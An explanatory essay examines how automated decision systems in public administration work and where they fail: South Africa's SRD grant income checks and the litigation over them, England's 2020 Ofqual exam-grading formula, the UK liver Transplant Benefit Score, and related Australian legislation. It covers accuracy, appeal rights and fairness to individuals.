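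Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026. It would require agencies to tell people when software has made a decision about them, explain the basis for the decision and guarantee a right to review. OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a parliamentary tracker with machine-written summaries, adds that the bill would generally stop agencies from automating discretionary judgements. The House of Representatives was still considering the bill in November.

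Meanwhile, the government was extending automation in disability and aged care. Its bill to reform the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people, lets computer systems make "evaluative determinations", a term that covers exercising discretion and forming a state of mind. Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, wrote in a LinkedIn post quoted by iTnews that automated decisions under the bill would be harder to review. *Robodebt encore?* (Weisenberger, 2026) reported that the bill passed in August amid a dispute over automation.

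In aged care, an assessor visits an older person and enters the findings into the Integrated Assessment Tool, which sets the level of funding. The tool put some people on a lower level after they asked for a new assessment because their health had got worse. The assessors cannot override it, even though they are trained, have met the applicant and may well know that the result is wrong. The health department received 834 requests for internal review after the tool became mandatory in November 2025. The Senate has passed a bill to restore the assessors' judgement, but the lower house had not yet passed it in July.

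Agencies also still say little about which decisions they automate. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner reviewed 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions and found that only four disclosed doing so, according to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*. None had published a policy on it. One agency stated publicly that it did not use artificial intelligence without human oversight, but other evidence showed that software calculated the fees in its online portal. The statement may be literally true, since a fee calculator is not artificial intelligence. Robodebt's averaging wasn't either, so a rule requiring agencies to disclose only artificial intelligence would not have covered it.

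### South Africa's bank and database checks

The Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month, about US$23, to South Africans aged 18 to 59 with an income of no more than R624 a month. The government created it in May 2020 as emergency relief during the pandemic and has extended it ever since.

The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) runs the grant. The regulations allow it to test an applicant's means with a signed declaration, a questionnaire and a "proxy means test". In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, Twala (2025), a High Court judge, describes the two automated parts of this proxy test. One searches government databases, including those for tax, unemployment insurance and student aid, for signs that the applicant has other support. The other checks with the applicant's bank how much money came in that month. If the two conflict,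 the bank's information prevails.

The bank check counts every deposit as income, so an applicant could lose the grant because of a loan, a gift, money held for a relative, or a deposit meant for a family member who shares the account. Daily Maverick (2026) reported that one woman lost her grant after a single payment of R1,000 towards her mother's burial put her over the limit. She could no longer support her daughter or herself. The software could not detect that the payment was for a funeral.

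The databases have a different fault. They are out of date and still list people for unemployment insurance or student aid after the payments have stopped. Both sides in the court case accepted that the databases were unreliable. The government's lawyers thought that applicants should keep their own entries current, which the judge called absurd because the databases belong to the government.

### How many people the checks wrongly exclude

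No one has a firm count of wrongful refusals. In 2021 the Southern African Labour and Development Research Unit, a university research group, estimated that the system falsely rejected 4.5 million of 13 million eligible claimants, or about 35%. The group based its estimate on the age of the employment data, which was one to two years old or more, and on how often people move in and out of work. This method is sensible, but less direct than reopening refused applications and checking them.

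Howson, Baduza and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic exclusion from a South African social assistance transfer*, found that the grant missed about half the people it was meant for. Their employer, the Institute for Economic Justice, is one of the two organisations that brought the court case. The figure also includes eligible people who never applied, so it doesn't measure the error rate of the automated checks. In a survey described in the institute's *SRD Exclusions Webinar Presentation* (2026), a quarter of those who had never received the grant had not applied for it, and on average 70% of this group had been eligible in each month studied. Some didn't know how to apply or had no device, and almost 12% thought they qualified but expected to be refused.

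The fall in approvals in 2022 is just as hard to interpret. New regulations that April made online applications compulsory and made the bank check's result final. Approvals dropped from 10.9 million in March to 5.6 million in April. Gaffley, a legal scholar, attributes the drop to the new digital process. But the same regulations lowered the income limit to R350, from the R595 the government had previously applied on appeal. Applications also fell by almost half, and the bank check can't have refused people who did not apply. After another legal challenge, the government raised the limit to R624, and by March 2023 it was approving 8.3 million of 14 million applications.

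### An appeal on the same evidence

Anyone SASSA refused could appeal online within 90 days to an independent tribunal. But the regulations barred applicants from submitting any information they had not given when they first applied, and the application form had no place for extra documents. The woman with the burial money therefore could not send the tribunal a letter from the undertaker. The tribunal would have seen the same deposit that the software had assessed and had no new reason to ignore it, so its review was nominal even if its members were careful and independent.

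At the appeal hearing in 2026, the organisations that brought the case said that 99% of appeals failed, which they called a "massive red flag" (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). We can learn very little here from an overturn rate of about 1%, though it would normally suggest that most of the original decisions were right. An appeal that admits no new evidence would uphold a wrong decision about as readily as a correct one.

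An applicant named Mtshali told Context, a news site of the Thomson Reuters Foundation, that dealing with the automated system was "like shouting into an empty room and only hearing your echo." SASSA replied that people it rejected could appeal online.

The people affected by the bank check could easily test it, as they could Robodebt's arithmetic. An applicant shown a list of the deposits SASSA had counted could quickly say which were wages and which were a cousin's bus fare. Probably only the applicant knows this. But these regulations did not require SASSA to ask, and an applicant who worked out the problem unaided could not present the explanation to the tribunal.

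### The state's defence and the High Court's ruling

The National Treasury, which joined the case to oppose it, argued that any system that hands out public money needs safeguards against fraud and waste, especially one this large. It called the bank check an "invaluable reform" because no other method could prove a person's income as reliably, and said that without it the state would in effect have to pay everyone who applied. It also warned that ignoring gifts and loans could raise the cost by as much as R60 billion a year. It admitted that some people regarded the check as a blunt instrument, but said that a wider appeal could correct wrongful refusals. The state's lawyers conceded that the existing appeal was too narrow.

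Judge Twala ruled against the government on 23 January 2025. He agreed that safeguards were necessary and that the application form's questions about applicants' money were legitimate. But he held that "income" means money a person receives regularly from work, business or investments, and that "financial support" means regular money to which the person has a legal right, so a one-off payment counts as neither. He declared the database check and the "fully automated" bank check unconstitutional, struck out the ban on new evidence, and ordered SASSA to accept applications at its offices.

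Twala's most contested finding was that the government had designed the checks to keep the number of recipients down. The government had estimated that 18.3 million people were eligible, but it had budgeted for far fewer. Kelle Howson of the Institute for Economic Justice argued similarly in Daily Maverick's *SRD grant system design has ‘ulterior purpose’ to exclude people* (2026) that the Treasury set the budget first, and officials then had to find ways to stay within it. The Treasury replied that the purpose was only to exclude people who did not qualify, and that nobody had ever gone unpaid because the money had run out.

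Nobody could tell from the refusals alone whether they came from a clumsy test of poverty or a deliberate way to save money. The budget is better evidence. It shows that officials had little reason to look for wrongful refusals, because finding and reversing them would have cost money they did not have, but it does not prove that officials intended those refusals. Twala's criticism of how the checks work does not depend on the motive, so it could survive even if a higher court disagreed with him about the motive.

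### The appeal

The Department of Social Development said it would appeal and that SASSA would keep running the grant under the existing rules. Twala granted permission to appeal, citing the case's "complexity and seriousness".

The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. Herman van Eeden, for the department and SASSA, told the judges that the system had about 15 million people in it and that replacing automation with human intervention would cause "administrative paralysis" (Damons, 2026, *South Africa: Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*). SASSA needs to verify people quickly because it awards the grant month by month. Van Eeden accepted that outdated databases could wrongly exclude people, but said that they could appeal and have their information corrected. Judge Pieter Meyer asked why SASSA's offices could not help people "without the means to even buy a cellphone".

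Van Eeden makes a strong point about scale, since nobody could interview 15 million people every month. Even a better appeal process could be a heavy burden. About 5.7 million applications failed in March 2023, and if one applicant in ten had sent in new evidence, the tribunal would have had 570,000 files to read for that month. But SASSA could combine software with officials. It could show refused applicants the deposits or database entries it relied on and let them explain online, which would leave staff with only the disputed cases. Some applicants would lie about their deposits, and SASSA would have to decide how much lying to accept in return for fewer wrongful refusals.

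The court reserved judgment and had still not ruled by 25 November 2026, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026). About eight million people were receiving the grant, which the government has extended to March 2028. The department has prepared a permanent income support policy to replace the grant, but the Treasury insisted that the policy wait for the judgment. A senior official told parliament that the department had designed the policy with the current grant's provisions in mind and would have to revise it if the court ruled against the regulations.

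## England's calculated exam grades of 2020

In the summer of 2020, England's exams regulator, Ofqual, replaced cancelled exams with a formula that relied mostly on the results of pupils who had taken the same subject at the same school in earlier years. Robodebt's formula, by contrast, used the earnings of the person it charged. Teachers ranked the current pupils, the formula set how many of each grade the school would get, and nobody approved the individual grades.

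The grades mattered most for A levels, which pupils in England usually take at 18 and universities use to choose students. About 275,000 people had entered that summer, mostly in three subjects each. A level grades run from A* to E, with U for a fail. The formula also covered GCSEs, which pupils take at 16.

### The government's instructions

In *Direction under S 129(6) of the Apprenticeships, Skills, Children and Learning Act* (2020), Gavin Williamson, then the education secretary, told Ofqual how to replace the exams. Schools would judge their pupils' ability, and Ofqual would use a single method to turn those judgements into grades. Ofqual had to ensure, as far as possible, that "the distribution of grades follows a similar profile to that in previous years".

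This made sense because universities and employers compare people who took their exams in different years, and a sudden jump in top grades is unfair to those who took them the year before.

The first of Ofqual's own aims was to give pupils the grades they would most likely have achieved in the exams. This aim concerned individual pupils, unlike Williamson's instruction, which concerned totals. A method can get the totals right and still give many pupils the wrong grade if the errors cancel out.

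### Why Ofqual kept the rankings

For each subject, teachers sent in the grade they thought each pupil would most likely have got, and ranked the pupils within each grade. Ofqual used the rankings for all classes but used the grades only for small ones.

Ofqual's technical report on the method, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), explains that teachers are better at ranking pupils than at predicting their grades, because comparing two pupils is easier than judging one against an abstract standard. A teacher who predicts one grade too high for every pupil gets every grade wrong but may still put the pupils in perfect order. In earlier studies, teachers predicted about half of grades correctly, a third too high and a sixth too low, but the correlation between their predictions and the real results was 0.76 to 0.85, where 1 would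 be perfect.

The grades that teachers sent in for 2020 were as generous as Ofqual expected. They would have raised the share of A* grades from 7.7% to 13.9%, and the share at B or above from 51.1% to 65%. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had generally predicted how a pupil would do on a good day. That is reasonable for one pupil, but some pupils have a bad day in a real exam. Some schools were also more generous than others, and Ofqual had no time to train teachers to a common standard.

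The rankings were weaker evidence than the correlations suggest. Even with a correlation of 0.8, many neighbouring pupils could be in the wrong order, and under the formula a pupil ranked one place lower could get a lower grade. Ofqual also noted some evidence that A level teachers had become worse at ranking pupils since the exams at the end of the first year stopped counting towards the final grade.

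### The formula

Ofqual called its method the Direct Centre Performance model, a "centre" being a school or college. For each subject at each school, it calculated the share of pupils who should get a given grade or better:

P = (1 − r)C + r(C + q − p)

- P is the share of this year's pupils who should get that grade or better.
- C is the share of the school's earlier pupils who did get it, counted over three years for A levels.
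- q is a prediction for this year's pupils. It is the share who would get the grade if they did as well as pupils across the country with similar earlier results, which for A levels means GCSEs.
- p is the same prediction for the school's earlier pupils.
- r is the share of pupils whose earlier results Ofqual could match to them. Ofqual worked this out for this year's pupils and for the earlier ones, and used the lower figure.

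The formula simplifies to P = C + r(q − p). A school's calculated results started from its past results, C, and moved up or down only if the 2020 pupils had better or worse GCSEs than their predecessors. If Ofqual could not match any pupils' records, r was zero and the calculated results were the same as the school's past results.

The exam boards then assigned pupils the grades in rank order. Finally, they placed every pupil on a scale with 100 marks for each grade and set national cut-offs on it, to bring each subject's results close to the national prediction. Senior examiners normally look at pupils' work before they recommend grade boundaries, but in 2020 there were no exam papers.

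Ofqual decided not to adjust grades for schools whose results were improving. It had found that only 0.8% of schools beat the national change in GCSE results in both 2015 and 2016, so a recent rise was a poor guide to the next year. The decision made sense for schools in general, but it disadvantaged pupils at the few that were getting better.

### A class of 20

Suppose a school had 60 pupils in a subject over the past three years and none of them got an A*. This year it has 20. One has GCSE results in the top tenth nationally, and the teachers rank that pupil first. The others have middling results, as the earlier pupils did. Ofqual can match records for 18 of the 20, including the strong pupil, and for a larger share of the earlier pupils, so r is 0.9.

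In the national figures that Ofqual used to illustrate its method, 36.1% of pupils in the top tenth got an A*, compared with 0.2% of those in the middling group. For this class, q is therefore the average of one pupil at 36.1% and 17 at 0.2%, which is 2.2%. For the earlier pupils, p is 0.2%. So for an A*:

P = 0 + 0.9 × (2.2 − 0.2) = 1.8%

That is about a third of one pupil, which rounds to zero. The table shows the result for every grade, with percentages rounded after the calculation.

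| Grade or better | Past results (C) | Prediction for past pupils (p) | Prediction for this year (q) | Result (P) | Pupils out of 20 | Ranks that get this grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 0% | 0.2% | 2.2% | 1.8% | 0 | None |
| A | 5% | 3.8% | 8.0% | 8.7% | 2 | 1–2 |
| B | 20% | 16.7% | 21.0% | 23.9% | 5 | 3–5 |
| C | 50% | 45.8% | 48.8% | 52.7% | 11 | 6–11 |
| D | 80% | 78.5% | 79.7% | 81.1% | 16 | 12–16 |
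| E | 95% | 95.8% | 96.0% | 95.2% | 19 | 17–19 |
| U | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 20 | 20 |

The strong pupil gets an A. Better work would not have changed the grade, because the formula counts a pupil's work only through the ranking, and this pupil was already first.

The strong pupil's GCSEs raised the school's number of As from one to two, but the extra A went to the pupil in second place. Two pupils with such GCSEs would have been enough for one A*, which would have gone to whichever of them the teachers ranked first.

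The strong pupil, at about 590 on a scale where A* normally began at 600, could still have received an A* if the national cut-off had dropped far enough, but that depended on results across the country. The pupil ranked last would fail because 5% of earlier pupils had failed, even if the teacher was sure that everyone would pass this year.

### The exception for small classes

No statistical model can reliably predict the results of three or four people, so Ofqual gave more weight to teachers' grades where numbers were small. It measured group size by the harmonic mean of the number of pupils entered in 2020 and the total for the earlier years. This is an average that falls closer to the smaller number. For the class of 20, with 60 earlier pupils, it is 30.

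If a class scored above 15, the formula alone determined its grades. If it scored below 5, or if the school had no past results in the subject, pupils got their teachers' grades. Between 5 and 15, Ofqual blended the two. For example, a class of five with 15 earlier pupils scored 7.5, so the teachers' grades had a weight of 75%.

Teachers' generous grading therefore still raised results in small classes, although Ofqual had removed its effect elsewhere. About 69% of schools offering A level music kept their teachers' grades in full, compared with 9% of those offering maths. The share of grades at A or above rose by 16.5 percentage points in music and by 0.8 in maths. Among pupils who took both maths and further maths, a less common subject with smaller classes, the share who got a higher grade in further maths than in maths rose from 0.2% to 3.1%.

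The share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points at independent schools, which charge fees, but by 2.0 at comprehensives and only 0.3 at sixth-form and further education colleges. Ofqual thought these differences were similar to those in a normal year, but class size probably explains part of them, since classes tend to be small at independent schools and large at colleges.

Ofqual considered lowering grades in larger classes to offset the generous teacher grades used for smaller ones. It decided against this because pupils in the larger classes would have received worse grades than the evidence supported. However, they still had to compete with pupils whose grades reflected their teachers' optimism.

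### How Ofqual tested the models

Ofqual and the exam boards compared 11 models. Some used regression, a standard statistical technique, to predict each pupil's marks or grades from earlier results. Three started from the school's own record, as the chosen model did. The testers used each model to predict the 2019 grades from earlier years' data, then counted how many predictions exactly matched the pupil's actual grade.

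The chosen model was right for 65.7% of pupils in A level biology, 56.7% in religious studies, 52.9% in drama and 50.0% in French. A variant that relied less on a school's past results when there were few of them did slightly better in all four subjects. Ofqual rejected it mainly because its errors were more closely related to the make-up of a school's pupils, such as the share with special educational needs. The regression models also had practical problems. Some failed to produce a stable answer, and four exam boards had to run the method consistently for up to 157 qualifications.

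In a wider test of 55 A level subjects, the chosen model's accuracy ranged from 68% in history to 27% in Italian. In maths it was 61%, so about 33,000 of some 84,000 pupils would have received a different grade from the one they earned. Ofqual preferred to count predictions within one grade of the real result. When it left out schools with fewer than 10 entries, accuracy on that measure was above 90% in 51 of the 55 subjects.

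These figures probably overstate the model's accuracy for larger classes. The testers had no teachers' rankings for 2019, so they ranked pupils by their actual exam marks. In 2020, any mistakes in teachers' rankings would have added to the error. But the tests also left out the model's special treatment of small classes, and that treatment may have improved accuracy for those classes.

Ofqual argued that its model was about as accurate as ordinary marking, because a typical examiner often gives marks that lead to a different grade from the senior examiner's. The errors may well be similar in size. But an examiner who makes a mistake has at least read the pupil's answers, and in a normal year the exam board can review the marking.

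### Results day

A level results came out on 13 August. That day, in the Department for Education's *Letter from Secretary of State for Education to Sally Collier 13 August*, Williamson wrote that the exam boards had standardised the grades so that the national picture was broadly in line with previous years. This was true. The share of grades at A or above was 27.6%, up 2.4 percentage points from 2019. Under the teachers' grades, it would have been 37.7%.

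Ofqual's report shows how the A level grades compared with those that teachers had sent in.

| Change from the teacher's grade | Share of A level grades |
|---|---|
| Lowered by three grades or more | 0.2% |
| Lowered by two grades | 3.3% |
| Lowered by one grade | 35.6% |
| Unchanged | 58.7% |
| Raised by one grade | 2.2% |

Ofqual said in its summary that 96.4% of final grades were the same as the teacher's estimate or within one grade of it. That figure includes grades lowered by one, and a student whose university offer required an A could lose the place by getting a B. About 281,000 grades were lower than the teachers' estimates, about 25,000 of them by two grades or more.

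### What a pupil could appeal

Williamson's direction allowed appeals only on the grounds that the process had used the wrong data, such as incorrect past results for the school, or that an exam board had made a mistake in applying the method. A pupil could not appeal on the grounds that their work deserved a better grade. The strong pupil in the class of 20 would have lost an appeal, because the data and the arithmetic were both correct.

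Williamson said that appeals should not seek to overturn teachers' professional judgement. This reasoning fits teachers' rankings of their students, which Ofqual had promised not to change. It is harder to apply to the grades teachers submitted, because the formula had already overridden a large share of them.

Pupils had little chance to object earlier. Ofqual told schools not to reveal the grades or rankings they had given to pupils or parents, so that nobody could pressure teachers. It had released a film and a factsheet about the model, but it withheld the precise details until results day. In its *Letter to heads of centre summer 2020 results*, Ofqual explained that some schools might otherwise have worked out their results early. The method was unusually open to inspection once Ofqual published the details, but a school could check most of the calculation and still have no argument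 to make on a pupil's behalf.

Pupils who thought they deserved better grades could sit an exam in the autumn or the following summer. This was the only option that tested their own work. But most university courses also start in the autumn, so pupils who took an exam would probably have started university a year late unless their university was flexible.

### Why the government withdrew the grades

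The government abandoned the model on 17 August, four days after results day, amid protests by pupils. A note in Ofqual's *Letter to Heads of Centre* (2020) gives the same date for the decision to award the teachers' grades instead. GCSE results were due three days later.

The model kept national results close to those of earlier years, as Williamson had asked, but individual grades were hard to explain. When an ordinary exam result disappoints a pupil, the exam board can point to the answers that lost marks. In 2020, many grades were lowered because earlier pupils at the school had not done well enough. Ministers had no way to show a particular pupil that the lower grade was right, and the appeals process did not cover that question.

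### Accuracy for the group and justice for one pupil

A grade certifies what one person knows and can do, so it should depend on that person's work. Under the formula, two pupils who did equally good work could get different grades because earlier pupils at their schools had done better or worse in 2018. In a normal year, national statistics help decide how many marks an A requires, but pupils still earn those marks themselves.

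In Ofqual's defence, the teachers' grades were unfair to individuals too. If one school is strict and another generous, equally good pupils get different grades because of who taught them. Pupils at the strict school have as much right to complain as the strong pupil in the class of 20. Teachers' grades were also only predictions, since nobody had sat the exam. Ofqual checked whether its results had changed the gaps between groups of pupils, such as those defined by sex, ethnicity or family background, and found no evidence that the process had introduced bias.

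This is a strong case for correcting teachers' grades, but it doesn't justify every correction the formula made. The formula's errors most hurt pupils who were much better than their school's previous pupils, while some weaker pupils at successful schools gained. Comparing large groups would easily miss this, because most pupils in any group are not exceptional for their school.

Grades that are too high and too low can offset each other in the national figures, but a pupil who wrongly gets a C is not helped when another pupil wrongly gets an A. Ofqual recognised that giving a significant proportion of pupils too low a grade would have "far more significant consequences" than giving them too high a one. It therefore built in some leniency, for instance by basing its predictions on past pupils who had sat every paper. It could not go much further without breaking the instruction to keep results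 similar.

Ofqual could have used the formula to set a school's likely results and let schools present evidence for pupils who did not fit the pattern, such as those whose GCSE grades were far above their predecessors'. That would have helped the strong pupil in the class of 20, but it would also have raised grades somewhat and required the exam boards to read a great many cases in a few weeks.

### The grades after the reversal

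Each pupil's final grade was the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated grade, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020). The small number of pupils whose grades the model had raised therefore kept the higher grade.

In *Letter from Dame Glenys Stacey to Rt Hon Gavin Williamson CBE MP*, Stacey (2020) told the education secretary on Ofqual's behalf that the share of A level grades at A or A* had risen by 13 percentage points overall, and the share of GCSEs at grade 4 or above, roughly the old grade C, had risen by 9. The A level increase was more than five times the increase the model had produced.

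Giving each student the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's grade removed the model's harshest mistakes but kept the generous mistakes of both methods. It also brought back most of the differences between strict and generous schools. A student who had narrowly missed an A in a 2019 exam could be competing for a university place with one who got an A because a teacher assumed they would have a good day in the exam.

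## How a survival score allocates donated livers in the United Kingdom

When someone in the UK dies and donates a liver, software ranks the adults waiting for one, and the hospital treating the person at the top gets the offer. Nobody tells the others that the software considered them, whereas pupils who lost out under England's exam formula received a grade they could complain about.

There are too few donated livers for everyone who needs one. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ allocation, counted 781 people on the liver transplant list at the end of March 2025. In 2023, the BBC's *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reported that 69 people had died the year before while waiting.

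### Allocation before and after 2018

Until March 2018, a patient's chances of receiving a liver depended partly on where the donor died. Each donor hospital belonged to the zone of one of the UK's transplant centres. *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* explains that, unless an urgent case elsewhere took priority, that centre received the first offer and its doctors chose the patient. They generally chose by need, measured with the UK End-stage Liver Disease score (UKELD), a formula based on a few blood tests.

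In 2013 a working group began looking for a system that would minimise deaths on the waiting list and maximise survival from the day a patient joined it. The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, describes the three goals the group could have chosen. Allocation by need prioritises the sickest people, although they may not live long after the operation. Allocation by utility prioritises the people who would live longest with the new liver, who are often the least sick. Allocation by benefit compares each person's survival with and without a transplant and prioritises the people with the biggest difference. The group recommended allocation by benefit in November 2014.

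The National Liver Offering Scheme, which began on 20 March 2018, covers livers from donors declared dead by brain-stem criteria. Some patients still come before everyone else, including people whose livers have suddenly failed and those who need several organs. For most other adults, the order depends on the Transplant Benefit Score.

The scheme excludes livers from donors whose hearts had stopped. These livers are about twice as likely to fail after the transplant, and they still go to the local centre, whose doctors choose the patient. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* shows that the UK carried out about 6,600 liver transplants between March 2018 and September 2025. In about 2,400 of them, the liver went to a patient the score had ranked.

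### How the software calculates the score

The software calculates a new score for every eligible patient each time a liver becomes available. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the current policy, lists 16 facts about the patient and six about the donor that are used in the score. The patient facts include age, several blood test results, fluid in the abdomen and, for cancer patients, the size and number of tumours. The donor facts include age, diabetes and cause of death.

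Two statistical models use these facts. One, called M1, predicts the patient's survival on the waiting list without a transplant. The other, M2, predicts survival after a transplant with this particular liver. NHS Blood and Transplant defines the score as the difference between the two predictions over five years:

Transplant Benefit Score = expected years alive in the next five with this liver (M2) − expected years alive in the next five without it (M1)

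The expected years are an average for similar patients. Suppose 85 of 100 people survive at least five years after a transplant. The calculation counts five years for each of them, even if some live another 40. If the other 15 live 20 months on average, the group's average is 4.5 years.

The software considers only patients who weigh within 20 kg of the donor, applies rules about blood groups and ranks the remaining patients by score. The centre treating the top patient has 45 minutes to respond. If it declines, the next patient gets the offer.

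The software uses a random draw that gives each liver a 10% chance of going to patients with "variant syndromes", which are conditions that justify a transplant although the risk of death may not be high. It ranks these patients by waiting time instead of by the score. One patient on this list had an itch so severe that they could hardly sleep. A score that measures only survival would give such a patient little priority.

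### An older and a younger patient

Suppose an older and a younger patient both match the same liver. The figures are illustrative, and the last three rows show what the score leaves out.

| | Older patient | Younger patient |
|---|---|---|
| Expected years alive in the next five, with the transplant | 4.5 | 4.9 |
| Expected years alive in the next five, without it | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| **Transplant Benefit Score** | **3.5** | **2.4** |
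| Expected years of life in total, with the transplant | 12 | 35 |
| Expected years of life in total, without it | 1 | 4 |
| Lifetime gain | 11 | 31 |

The younger patient would gain almost three times as many years, but the older one gets the offer because years after the fifth don't count. Even if the younger patient were certain to survive for five years after the operation, their score would rise only from 2.4 to 2.5. To overtake the older patient, the younger one would have to become so ill that expected survival without a transplant fell below 1.4 years.

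Most of the difference between the two scores comes from M1, because the patients' expected survival differs by 1.5 years without a transplant but by only 0.4 years with one. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues describe the same pattern in the real scheme in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* Expected survival with a transplant is about 4.5 years for most groups of patients, so it hardly affects the ranking. The score mostly measures how soon people would die without a transplant, which the old system also tried to measure.

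A rule that always chose the sickest patient would therefore pick the older one as well. There is good reason to do so, because the older patient will probably die soon and the younger one may live long enough to get another liver. But the younger one's chance is weaker if other older patients keep joining the list and ranking higher.

### What the published analyses found about age

In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group warned that counting only five years would underestimate the benefit to younger people. It also pointed out that young adults would have to compete with all other adults, while children had priority for small livers. According to Narayanan and colleagues, the developers chose five years because data were readily available for that period but not for longer follow-up. In their 2024 paper, the developers acknowledged the five-year limit as a weakness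 but didn't mention its effect on younger patients.

In November 2023 a Financial Times investigation, which Narayanan and colleagues recount, brought the issue to wider attention. It described Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions, who learned of the score by accident. Her liver doctors knew little about it, and when she asked the NHS to explain it, staff repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were.

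The following year, a modelling study by Attia, Webb and colleagues in *The Lancet Healthy Longevity* examined how the predicted benefit changed with age and severity of illness. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient groups, quotes the main finding that the predicted benefit rose with age. Some older patients who were not sick enough to qualify for the list would have scored higher than many younger patients with a UKELD above 60, which the researchers classed as high to urgent.

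This problem is more serious than the one in the illustrative pair, where the older patient was closer to death. In the study, an older person could rank first while being less ill on the NHS's own measure. But the finding is narrower than Trivedi's claim, because it covers "many" younger patients rather than everyone under 45. It also concerns the scores the formula would produce, so it can't show how many younger people died because of them.

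The BBC reported that younger patients were also waiting 156 days longer on average than patients over 60. Some of that gap predates the score. Social Care Today's *Liver transplant waiting list limbo enforced on young people* says that before 2018, people aged 26 to 39 waited an average of 172 days, about 40 days longer than the over-60s. The gap roughly quadrupled, which may be what the BBC's headline refers to.

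### Why cancer patients rarely received offers

The score also underestimated the need of people with hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common cancer that starts in the liver. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) drew attention to the problem. M1 predicted that a patient with this cancer would live longer without a transplant than an otherwise identical patient who didn't have it, which lowered the cancer patient's score. In the scheme's first three years, not counting a suspension during the pandemic, cancer patients rarely got livers through it.

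Narayanan and colleagues trace the fault to separate models, built from separate data, for patients with and without cancer. Perhaps the cancer patients in the data were younger or healthier in other ways. Each model could look sensible by itself, and reading its weights would not expose the problem. To find it, someone had to run both models on the same imaginary patient and compare the results.

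*Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* proposes an alternative benefit score that uses a single model for both groups.

Other doctors defended giving some cancer patients lower priority. A reader's comment on Narayanan and colleagues' essay cites a reply in *The Lancet* by Raj and colleagues, who argued that young people with cancer often have more stable livers and can do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. That may justify making some of them wait, but it doesn't explain why a tumour should lengthen the same person's predicted survival.

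NHS Blood and Transplant has changed the score twice since 2018. On 4 October 2022 it updated the weights and survival curves in the models, partly to correct the problem with cancer. It reported that its statisticians had first run simulations to see how different versions would affect deaths on the waiting list, years of life and the mix of people receiving transplants. On 23 May 2023 it set the weight for being a hospital inpatient to zero in the models for patients without cancer. Neither change removed the five-year limit. In April 2025 the patient groups were still asking whether the cancer correction had worked.

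In September 2019, an update to the kidney and pancreas schemes accidentally changed the liver software. The untested change affected how many patients appeared in the software's rankings. NHS Blood and Transplant removed it after eight days.

### NHS Blood and Transplant's defence

NHS Blood and Transplant told the BBC that it had to make difficult decisions and that the system was saving lives. Before the launch, the system's developers had compared four ways of allocating livers: the existing system, M1 alone, M2 alone and the combined score. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* explains that they simulated each one on patients whose records they had not used to build the models, and counted deaths on the waiting list and years of life. According to *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate*, a review of the field, ranking by benefit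 reduced deaths and produced the most years of life.

After 2018, livers shifted from younger to older patients, as the critics say, but short-term deaths on the waiting list also fell, and death rates became similar across age groups. This is the strongest point in the scheme's favour, because it suggests that livers went to people who had previously been more likely to die waiting.

The longer record is less clear. Before the scheme, 10% to 11% of adults died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. In the yearly groups since then, the figure has ranged from 6% to 12%, according to NHS Blood and Transplant. The pandemic disrupted transplants during this period, and the supply of livers also changed.

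Narayanan and colleagues accept that the new system saves more lives than the old one, but suspect that M2 contributes little to the improvement. M1 may measure need better than UKELD did. The scheme also began offering livers nationally, so very sick patients could get livers that would previously have stayed in other zones. NHS Blood and Transplant would have had to try national sharing with the old score to separate these effects.

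The claim about life-years is harder to check. It is too early to know how long most people who received a transplant after 2018 will live, so the evidence comes mainly from simulations. The monitoring report compares survival only up to one year after the transplant, and it found no significant difference from before.

### What surgeons, patients and the monitoring committee can see

Each liver offered to a surgeon is for one named patient. The surgeon can study the donor's medical details and decline the liver, but can't give it to a sicker patient in the same hospital. A human is in the loop for the patient who receives the offer, but nobody approves the decision to pass over the people ranked lower.

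If a patient has waited a year without an offer, the surgeon also can't tell from the wait alone whether the patient narrowly missed ten livers or was never close. The surgeon receives no notice of refusal, and the patient's file looks the same in both cases.

Surgeons have more freedom in allocating livers outside the scheme. PSC Support's *NLOS*, the charity's response to a 2025 review of the scheme, calls these livers a lifeline for some of the charity's members. PSC is primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease that doctors usually diagnose in people's twenties or thirties. If surgeons give these livers to younger patients who have missed out because of their scores, waiting-time figures will understate the score's effect. Those patients also accept a higher risk that the transplant will fail.

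Patients can find out what goes into the score, but a list of inputs can mislead them. The policy still lists inpatient status as an input, although it has had zero weight for patients without cancer since 2023. When the scheme began, PSC Support told patients that the score took account of their time on the list. The British Liver Trust says waiting time usually doesn't count.

Meredith learned more from an online calculator built by Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist, and his team. It showed her how heavily the score depended on age. Narayanan and colleagues cite this as evidence that people can see how a model affects them without understanding its internal workings. But a calculator can't give patients their place in the queue, because that also depends on the donor and on everyone else's scores.

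Neither Meredith nor her doctors could appeal against her score or override it. A national panel can let someone who doesn't meet the usual criteria join the waiting list, but this doesn't give them higher priority.

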